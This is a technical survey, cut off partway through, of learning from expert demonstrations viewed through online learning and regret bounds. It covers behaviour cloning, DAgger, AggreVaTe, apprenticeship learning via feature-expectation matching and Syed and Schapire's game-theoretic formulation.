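# Learning from Expert Demonstrations as Online Learning: What Regret Guarantees Say About an Expert's Objective

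## Experts, objectives and regret: the basic terms

Learning from demonstrations is an area of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by watching an expert, without being told what the expert is trying to achieve. Researchers study how well the learner can come to act and how much it finds out about the expert's objective along the way. Much of the theory uses tools from online learning, the study of decisions made round after round in a setting that may change or even be hostile. Its guarantees are bounds on regret, the learner's total shortfall against a stated standard.

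*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of the things a driver trades off on a highway: keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of the curb and of pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A standard planning algorithm needs a numerical weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but nobody has a formula for happiness in terms of lanes and gaps between cars. Engineers usually adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

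Showing the task is much easier. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned to imitate each of five driving styles from only two minutes of simulated driving. The traffic is different every time, so the learner can't just replay the recorded steering and has to extract something more general from the recording. The main disagreement in the field is about what to extract.

### Decision processes and value

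The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, for example, the car moves at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road. Ten times a second, the driver chooses among five actions, which are to steer into one of three lanes or to leave the road on the left or the right. Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function. The learner is given everything in the MDP except R.

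A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward t steps ahead counting only γ^t as much as a reward now:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Some papers use a fixed number of steps instead of a discount, and costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign.

It helps to separate what a policy does from how good that is. The occupancy measure of a policy, ρ(s, a), is how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there, on average and with later visits discounted. It makes no reference to reward. To get the value, multiply each entry by the reward for that pair and add up:

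V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

So a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure. This also holds with a fixed horizon. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) write a policy's total cost as the number of steps times its expected one-step cost in the states it visits.

Real problems have far too many states for a table of this kind, and most authors shrink it with features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as "the car is in the right lane" or "the car has just hit another one", and φ(s) is the list of k such measurements. The standard assumption is that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s), with known features and unknown weights w. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature:

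μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remark that the name is a somewhat misleading abbreviation, since it hides both the summing and the discounting. Because the weights are constant, they come out of the expectation, and

V(π) = w·μ(π)

A policy's k feature expectations therefore determine its value under any reward in the class. If each state-action pair has its own feature, μ is the occupancy measure.

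Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driving style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, illustrates this arithmetic. They scaled the totals so that the lane entries are roughly shares of driving time. The human driver spent 0.598 of the time in the right lane and had no collisions, while the learned policy spent 0.604 there and had almost none. Abbeel and Ng print six of the weights behind the learned policy, and the largest in absolute value are −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for driving off the road on the left and 0.032 for the right lane. Multiplying each of the six weights by its total and adding the results gives 0.0214 for both the driver and the learned policy, although they divided their time between the lanes slightly differently.

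Later arguments rely heavily on another consequence of linearity. Suppose an agent picks one of several policies at random before it starts and follows it to the end. The feature expectations of this mixed policy are the average of those of its component policies, and its value is the average of their values, whatever the reward weights are. Averaging policies in this way is therefore valid, even though averaging two steering commands at a junction is not.

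### Online learning and regret

In online learning, the learner makes a choice in each of T rounds, observes the resulting loss, and adjusts before the next round, rather than learning from a fixed dataset. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines the subject as regret minimisation under worst-case assumptions, so the rounds need not resemble one another and an adversary may choose the losses.

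In the simplest version the learner has k options. In round t it picks probabilities p_t over them, and then learns the cost c_t(i) of every option i. Its regret after T rounds is

Regret = Σ p_t·c_t − min over i of Σ c_t(i)

or the learner's total cost minus the total cost of the one option that turned out best. Nobody could have known that option in advance. The comparison is still a fair one, because it holds a single choice fixed for all T rounds; matching the best choice in each separate round would be hopeless against an adversary. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, recommends dividing regret by T when comparing it with the error of an ordinary optimisation method. A no-regret algorithm is one for which this average shortfall tends to zero whatever the costs turn out to be. The name is a little generous, since total regret may go on growing for ever,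 only more slowly than T.

Regret means little until an author specifies both the comparator and the loss. Authors define these very differently, so regret that is small under one definition may be large under another. In Ross and colleagues' work, each choice is a whole policy, its loss is its disagreement with the expert in the states that the learner's current policy visits, and the comparator is the best policy in the learner's own class, which may be worse than the expert. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, also studies "dynamic" regret, which compares against the best choice in every round.

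### The multiplicative-weights update

One algorithm turns up so often in this literature that it is worth having in full. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, introduce it with a person who must predict each morning whether a stock will rise or fall and who can listen to a panel of advisers. Following the majority fails, since most of the panel may be wrong every day. The better plan is to keep a weight for each adviser and cut the weight of those who err. (The online-learning literature calls these advisers "experts". They have nothing to do with the expert who gives demonstrations.)

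In general form, every option starts with weight 1, and the learner picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing the costs, which lie between −1 and 1, it multiplies:

W_{t+1}(i) = W_t(i) · (1 − η c_t(i))

Here η is a small step size, at most one half. The Hedge algorithm, also called exponential weights, multiplies by exp(−η c_t(i)) instead and behaves almost identically.

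The proof that this works follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at k. In each round the sum shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − η(p_t·c_t), which is at most exp(−η p_t·c_t). After T rounds it is therefore no more than k·exp(−η × the learner's total cost). On the other hand, the sum can't be smaller than the weight of any one option, and the weight of option i is at least exp(−η × the total cost of i − η²T). Putting the two bounds together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

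learner's total cost − total cost of option i ≤ ηT + (ln k)/η

for every option, including the best. Choosing η = √(ln k / T), which requires T to be at least 4 ln k, makes the right-hand side 2√(T ln k). In words, a learner that keeps paying drives the total weight down, and one good option is enough to hold it up, so the learner cannot do much worse than that option for long.

The argument puts no condition on the costs beyond their range. They can be correlated, or chosen by someone who has seen the learner's probabilities. The bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm, so over 10,000 rounds the bound on average regret is about 0.033 with 15 options and about 0.074 with a million. No algorithm improves on this order of growth in the worst case. The method is decades old and still used in this field. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), an analysis of learning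 from noisy expert feedback, bases several of its results on exponential weights over a finite class of policies.

### Two no-regret players

Regret bounds hold against an adversary, which makes them useful for solving games. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let the row player choose probabilities x, the column player choose probabilities y, and x·Ay be the row player's expected payoff. A pair of strategies is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies alone.

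The fact that the rest of the theory uses again and again is this: if both players run no-regret algorithms against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Waugh and Bagnell (2014), in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, give a proof of a few lines. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε, and write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies. The row player's regret bound means that no fixed x′ would have earned more than ε above what row in fact earned per round, and the column player's bound means that no fixed y′ would have saved more than ε. Add the two inequalities and the actual earnings cancel, leaving

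x′·Aȳ − x̄·Ay′ ≤ 2ε for every x′ and y′

Setting y′ = ȳ shows that the row player can gain at most 2ε by leaving x̄, and setting x′ = x̄ shows that the column player can gain at most 2ε by leaving ȳ. So the averages x̄ and ȳ form a 2ε-approximate equilibrium.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, had already used a closely related argument, in which one learner faces an opponent who always chooses the most damaging reply. It gave them a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem, which holds that in such games it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first. With multiplicative weights, the error falls like √(ln k / T). As Tsuchiya recounts, it falls faster, in proportion to 1/T, if both players run a variant of Hedge that counts the latest payoff twice.

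The guarantee covers the average strategies, but the strategies in use at any given moment may keep cycling. This can happen in rock, paper, scissors if each player leans towards whatever would have beaten the other so far. In Syed and Schapire's game for learning from demonstrations, one player picks the reward weights w, the other picks a policy π, and the payoff is w·μ(π) − w·μ_E, where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the policy and the expert. Cycling is tolerable here because the average of the policies played is a mixed policy, which the learner can carry out.

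### Performance and recovery

In that game, the side choosing w can pick rewards that the expert never had, so performing like the expert is a different task from finding the expert's reward.

Performance has a natural yardstick, the gap V(π_E) − V(π) between the expert's policy and the learner's, measured under the expert's own reward. It may seem odd that anyone can bound this gap without knowing the reward, but linearity makes it possible. If μ(π) lies within distance ε of μ_E, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then

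| w·μ(π) − w·μ_E | ≤ ε

The right-hand side does not contain w, so the bound holds for all weights. It therefore holds for the true weights but does not identify them. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee rests on matching feature expectations, not on recovering the reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) applies the same standard to a learner that answers a stream of questions and sees a demonstrator's answers but never observes a reward. The learner's total shortfall against the demonstrator is still at most of order √(T log |R|), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions.

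Judging whether an expert's reward has been recovered requires a separate measure that compares the inferred reward with the real one. Requiring them to be equal would be too strict, because doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Any claim of recovery must therefore specify which differences it ignores.

Another of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles shows that a learned policy can imitate a demonstrator well even when the learned weights misrepresent the demonstrator's objective. The demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The learned policy imitated this well, spending all its time in the middle lane with a collision score of 0.054 against the demonstrator's 0.060. Yet the learned weight on collisions was +0.009, a slight reward, so anyone who took these weights as the driver's objective would wrongly conclude that the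 driver wanted to crash. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees nothing about the weights, and Abbeel and Ng found most of the values they obtained intuitively sensible.

Recovering the expert's objective is the older aim. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to determine the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, part of the motivation was that humans and animals have no reward function one can look up. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the field more loosely, as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour. Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*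 (2000), two for an expert whose whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a limited set of recorded trajectories. They noted that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. They had in mind using IRL both to acquire skills and to discover what a natural system is optimising.

Researchers have since developed four views of what the learner should aim for. One is to copy the expert's actions by learning to predict what the expert did in each recorded state. Another is to match the expert's results, so that the learner does about as well as the expert under every reward the expert might plausibly have. A third is to choose well in each round while watching the expert's choices, without settling on a single estimate of the objective. The last is to recover the objective itself and then act on it, including in situations the expert never faced.

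## Copying the expert's actions

A learner that did what the expert would have done in every situation would get the expert's results, whatever the expert was trying to achieve. This argument for imitation holds even if the expert isn't optimal for any objective, and nobody has to choose features, know the transition probabilities or solve a planning problem.

The guarantee also covers any score between 0 and 1 that could be computed from a complete run, including scores nobody thought to measure. If the learner's runs follow nearly the same probability distribution as the expert's, their average scores are nearly the same too. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact bound. The learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, a standard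 measure of difference that is zero when they coincide. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, by contrast, covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features they chose.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy an expert's actions. It fits a policy to recordings of the expert by ordinary supervised learning, with each state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that training a language model to predict the next word-piece of a text is a special case, in which the text so far is the state and the next word-piece is the action.

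### Why small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that test cases resemble training cases. A cloned policy breaks this assumption, because its own actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. At each step it has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. The mistake may take it somewhere the recordings never went, where it can go on making mistakes until the end, at a cost of up to T. With T chances to go wrong, the extra cost can reach about T × ε × T, and Ross and colleagues state the bound as

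J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

where J is total expected cost.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the quadratic bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further consequences, the bound would be Tε = 0.1. Performance could therefore differ by a factor of 100 at an error rate that would look excellent on a test set.

The quadratic growth can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor receives the previous correct output during training but its own previous output in use. For these values of ε and T, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, which is the number we would get if each mistake carried over to the following outputs until a second mistake happened to cancel it.

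### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states the learner actually reaches.

1. Record the expert doing the task and fit a first policy to the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and note the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
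4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After N rounds, the algorithm returns whichever policy does best on validation. During data collection, the expert may control the system some of the time, which helps when the early policies are so bad that they mostly visit irrelevant states.

Each round supplies one loss function for online learning: ℓ_i(π) is the average disagreement between a policy π and the expert in the states visited by π_i, the policy that runs in round i. Refitting to all the data amounts to choosing the policy with the lowest total loss so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. It has no regret if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. So

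(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight and γ_N is the average regret, which tends to zero. Each term on the left is a policy's disagreement with the expert in its own states, which is exactly what cloning leaves uncontrolled. Since the average is small, at least one of the policies must do this well.

It remains to turn disagreement into cost. Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, then gives

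J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε

for any policy whose disagreement in its own states is ε. If the expert can recover from any slip at a cost of about 1, the bound in the numerical example falls from 10 to 0.1. If one slip can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it should, because the two values of ε refer to different states. Cloning's error rate is measured on states the expert visits, whereas DAgger's ε_N is measured on states that a series of imperfect learners visit, and a weak policy class may have no member that does well on all of those. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, therefore describes the bounds as dependent on the loss achievable at the visited states, not as guarantees for finite data. The comparator is also a little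 odd because, as *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, it doesn't evaluate each candidate policy on the runs that policy would produce.

Ross and colleagues compared three ways of training a linear controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The controller steered from a shrunken screen image, and a human supplied the correct steering for training. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Plain cloning didn't improve with more data, because good laps are much alike and contain no examples of recovery. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, which collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart never fell after 15 rounds.

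In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger's player also got stuck, but the expert labeled those states and the player learned to jump. It covered about 3,000 units of stages that were about 4,250 units long. The gain was smaller on handwriting recognition, where each predicted letter helps to predict the next. Cloning got 83.6% of characters correct and DAgger got 85.5%. In this task, an early mistake affects only a small part of the next input.

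### Counting the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, which can lead to very bad behavior. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate, because its advice is always to go straight. A learner trained only to agree with the expert could therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

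Their algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) replaces disagreement with the expert's cost-to-go, the total future cost if the expert takes over after a given action. In each trial, the current policy runs until a random moment, takes an exploratory action and hands control to the expert, who finishes the task while the algorithm records the cost. Over many trials the learner finds out which actions leave the expert in trouble. The online loss in each round is the expert's expected cost-to-go after the learner's action, and with a no-regret learner the limiting bound is

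J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T·ε_class

Here ε_class measures how far the best policy in the class falls short of always choosing the action with the lowest cost-to-go. The factor u no longer appears because the loss already accounts for how much each mistake matters.

AggreVaTe has two drawbacks. It requires someone to observe or estimate the costs, so it is no longer imitation without a reward signal. It also assumes that the learner can follow the expert's path. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road between two cliffs and a long safe one. The expert drives the short road easily, but no policy in the learner's class can stay on it. The learner still takes the short road because the expert's cost-to-go there is low, and it eventually falls, even though a policy that takes the safe road was available.

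### When cloning is enough

For over a decade the standard lesson was that cloning costs T² and interaction costs T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this gap came from the analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the learner log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the action the expert took. This is the loss that language models already use. For a deterministic expert and n recorded runs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

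shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the learner's class and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The horizon T doesn't appear separately. The older analysis had an extra factor of T, so for a 100-step task the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy drops by about a hundred, constants aside.

The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. The log losses over a run add up to the negative log-probability of all the expert's choices in it, so minimising the sum gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of the expert's distribution over runs. The probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because they take the same actions and see the same states until they first disagree. A bound that holds on the expert's runs therefore holds unchanged on the learner's. The old argument combined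 two worst cases that can't occur together, because the per-step error rate is hardest to estimate when mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, but mistakes compound most when they are spread over many.

The result depends on three assumptions. The policy class must contain the expert's policy, a condition called realizability. The total reward must be bounded by R; if the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = T and the bound still grows linearly with T. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as a single neural network does, because log |Π| grows with T if each step has a separate policy. If the expert acts randomly, the error generally shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. In that case, with rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow as T² even if the learner can query the expert.

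Foster and colleagues also prove that querying can't improve on the deterministic bound in every case. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and mistakes are easy to recover from, yet every algorithm, interactive or not, has a shortfall of order T/n. In their experiments on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's shortfall, with rewards rescaled, stayed about flat as the task grew longer. It rose with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this rise to the expert's policy becoming more complex and therefore harder to learn, rather than to compounding errors.

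Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the statistical picture for cloning "fairly complete". That seems right when the assumptions hold, but they often don't. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the horizon penalty returns when the policy class doesn't contain the expert. Any method that adds up per-step losses, including interactive ones, can then do worse than the best policy in the class by a factor of order T, measured in squared Hellinger distance. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the method they give for extracting it is computationally impractical.

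Continuous actions cause another problem, because a learner never reproduces a steering angle exactly, so checking whether it took "the same action" is no longer useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems in which small disturbances die out on their own, yet any smooth, simple imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with T. The recordings are consistent with two versions of the system, and corrections that are right for one destabilise the other. On their hard test system, applying random controls eventually beat every learned policy. Executing several predicted actions at a time helped considerably, as did diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that rounding actions to a finite set still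 leaves a lower bound of order T times the sum of the statistical and rounding errors. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walker, which also has continuous actions, did not show these problems.

### What asking can still add

Querying the expert can still help a lot in some problems. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first move is random in a very complicated way, but a simple second move corrects any bad start. An offline learner restricted to its policy class has to learn the complicated first move, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a handful of episodes. In another example, one state reveals which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state and queries the expert identifies the policy almost at once, while DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't explore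 on purpose.

The comparison with cloning also depends on what is counted. Foster and colleagues count complete labelled runs, whereas *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states. Its version of DAgger asks the expert about one randomly chosen state per run and updates immediately. This version has a better guarantee than cloning if a queried label costs much less than R/u times as much as a recorded one. If a run can earn a reward of 1,000 (R) and recovering from a slip loses at most 10 (u), that ratio is 100, so a queried label can cost several times as much as a recorded one and the guarantee is still better. In four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps each, this DAgger matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

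The case for querying the expert is stronger when demonstrations contain mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers an expert who slips with probability η at each of T steps, and a learner who wants to match what the expert would achieve without slips. A learner that only has recordings needs a number of them that grows like (1 − η)^(−T). With a 5% slip rate and 100 steps, only about one recording in 170 is free of slips. A learner that can query the same expert in the states the learner itself reaches needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with T, at least when the pattern of slips is known. This helps explain why language models often learn better when a teacher model scores text they wrote themselves than when they copy the teacher's text.

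Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction can also help when the learner's network is too small to represent the expert's policy but can represent the expert's value function, the expected future reward after each action. They prove that a learner allowed to query the expert along its own path can succeed in this case without observing rewards, and that no offline learner can do so in general. In simulation, their algorithm beat both cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

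### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

All these results assume that the task restarts after each run, so a car that crashes begins the next run back on the road. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption. Their imitator acts indefinitely without restarting, in an environment that may depend on its entire history, and the demonstrator can take over at any step.

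The imitator starts with a countable list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the hypotheses by probability and selects every one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest that any selected hypothesis gives that action, and any remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose two hypotheses are selected, one giving left 0.7 and right 0.3, the other left 0.6 and right 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If no action had positive probability under both hypotheses, it would always ask. The imitator uses these queries only to get an action and doesn't try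 to learn a reward from them.

Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the truth stays in the leading set for ever. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

so questions become rarer and rarer, though they may never stop. When the truth does stay in the leading set, the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. The main theorem concerns events. If something would have been extremely unlikely over the first t steps with the demonstrator in charge, then it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem covers any event one can define from the actions and observations, however catastrophic, and nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad.

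In a toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It has about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client ever quit. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the right-hand side of the bound on questions is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the left-hand side can't exceed the number of steps. The same constant appears in the theorem on unlikely events, so in this example that theorem gives no useful bound for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend poorly on α and w. They say the main weaknesses are that α must be chosen well and that the hypotheses must include the true demonstrator. The theorem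 on events also requires that the world respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the action.

### Where nobody can supply the action

Querying the expert helps only while the expert is available. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that trains in one environment and then has to act in another with different transitions, without further advice. If the expert would visit entirely new states there, even infinitely many recordings from the old environment can't determine what the expert would do in them. Many policies fit the recordings perfectly but choose different actions in the new states, and the imitation objective doesn't favour any one of them.

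Goel and colleagues propose a learner that follows one policy that fits the recordings, compares it with a small set of others that fit equally well, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently. To choose the set, the learner needs to see which states the expert visits in the new environment, but not the expert's actions there. They prove that this learner rarely stops in the old environment and has low regret in the new one until it stops, though the bound doesn't cover what happens afterward. In their illustration, a car trained on dry, sunny roads pulls over in a blizzard.

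## Matching the expert's results under every possible objective

A learner that copies actions has nothing to go on in states where nobody has shown it what to do. Apprenticeship learning gives it more freedom. The learner may act differently from the expert anywhere, as long as it does about as well as the expert under every reward function in a given class. In exchange, the designers must list the features that the reward might depend on, and the learner must be able to plan, which takes a model of how the world responds to its actions. (The next section drops the need for a ready-made model.)

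The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert tries to maximise a weighted sum of the features, "without necessarily succeeding".

### Why matching totals is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The second assumption implies that the weight vector w has length at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. So if a policy's feature expectations μ(π) are within distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, the policy's value w·μ(π) differs from the expert's value w·μ_E by at most ε for every admissible w.

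If the true reward depends on something missing from the feature list, such as the passengers' comfort, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error that the best weighting of the features makes in any state. A separate feature for every state-action pair would remove this risk, but the learner would then have to match the expert's whole occupancy measure, which takes many more demonstrations. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) instead learns the features along with the policy, on the assumption that features good at distinguishing behaviours can also express the expert's reward.

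### The projection algorithm

It helps to picture each policy as a point in k-dimensional space, with its feature expectations as coordinates. A learner that picks among several policies at random before it starts can reach any point between them. The expert is also a point, and the learner has to get close to it. There are far too many policies to list, so the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, finds useful ones one at a time:

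1. Pick any policy and let μ̄ be its feature expectations.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. A feature gets a positive weight if the expert collects more of it than the current mixture does, and a negative weight if the expert collects less.
3. Plan the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from μ̄ to this new point and move μ̄ to the place on the line closest to μ_E.
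5. Stop if μ̄ is within ε of μ_E. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The final μ̄ is a weighted average of the policies found along the way, so the learner can carry it out as a mixed policy. Designers who don't want a random mixture can instead pick an acceptable policy from its components, and they need to examine at most k + 1 of them.

Step 3 is what guarantees progress. The best policy for w scores at least as high on w as the expert does. Its point therefore lies at least as far from μ̄ in the expert's direction as the expert's own point, and the line towards it passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ was. Working out how much closer, Abbeel and Ng show that the number of rounds is at most of order

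k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over recordings. For the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

of them. The number of states appears in neither formula, though it does affect how long each round of planning takes.

Abbeel and Ng call the choice of w an inverse reinforcement learning step because w is a guess at the expert's reward, under which the expert outscores every policy the learner has found so far. But the guess changes in every round to reflect the remaining mismatch. When the algorithm stops, no admissible weight vector, including the last guess, separates the expert from the mixture by more than ε. Abbeel and Ng therefore warn that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the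 method as a practical replacement for recovering the reward.

Later work made the search faster without changing what it finds. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method from 1956. This result removes the logarithm from the bound on the number of rounds. They also added "away steps", which take weight off policies that earlier rounds put into the mixture and later rounds made unnecessary. With away steps, the number of rounds grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². However, the new bound includes a constant that depends on the shape of the set of achievable totals, and they left open how to bound that constant from the properties of the decision process. Away steps converged faster on their small grid and driving tasks.

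### A test on a large grid

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent tries to move in one of four directions, but 30% of its moves go in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block a positive reward with probability one in ten. The learner did not know the rewards, but it had one feature per block, which recorded whether the agent was in that block. When μ_E was known exactly, the projection method converged slightly faster than their other algorithm, which finds w by the same kind of computation as a support vector machine.

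They then estimated μ_E from recordings and compared the apprentice with three imitators. The first repeated the expert's action in cells the expert visited in the recordings and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each block. One always took the expert's most frequent action in that block, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies there. The apprentice approached the expert's performance after a few recordings, far fewer than the cell-by-cell imitator needed. The block imitators never matched the expert, because one rule for a whole block is too crude to reproduce the expert's behavior. Given which blocks had rewards, but not the sizes of those rewards, the apprentice needed even fewer recordings.

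The comparison favours the apprentice, which had the transition probabilities and an exact planner. It only had to learn which blocks were worth visiting, whereas the imitators also had to learn from the recordings how to get there. The result is good evidence that a short list of features can replace many demonstrations when a model is available, but it provides little evidence about which approach is better without a model.

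### Making the reward an opponent

Syed and Schapire objected that a policy that matches the expert's totals performs about as well as the expert, so it performs poorly if the expert does. They wanted a policy that is never much worse than the expert and is better where possible.

Their change to the assumptions looks minor. Features now lie between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The designers must therefore define each feature so that more of it is better, for example "not touching another car" instead of "touching another car". The apprentice then looks for the mixed policy ψ with the largest lead over the expert under the worst admissible weights:

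v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

This is a zero-sum game between a reward player, who picks w, and a policy player, who picks ψ. The game matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, and the entry for feature i and policy j is

G(i, j) = μ_j(i) − μ_E(i)

or how much more of feature i policy j collects than the expert does. With 5 actions and only 100 states, the matrix would have about 10⁷⁰ columns.

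The apprentice seems to be at a disadvantage, because it commits itself first and the weights come afterwards. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, however, the value of the game is the same if the weights come first:

v* = min over w of max over ψ of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

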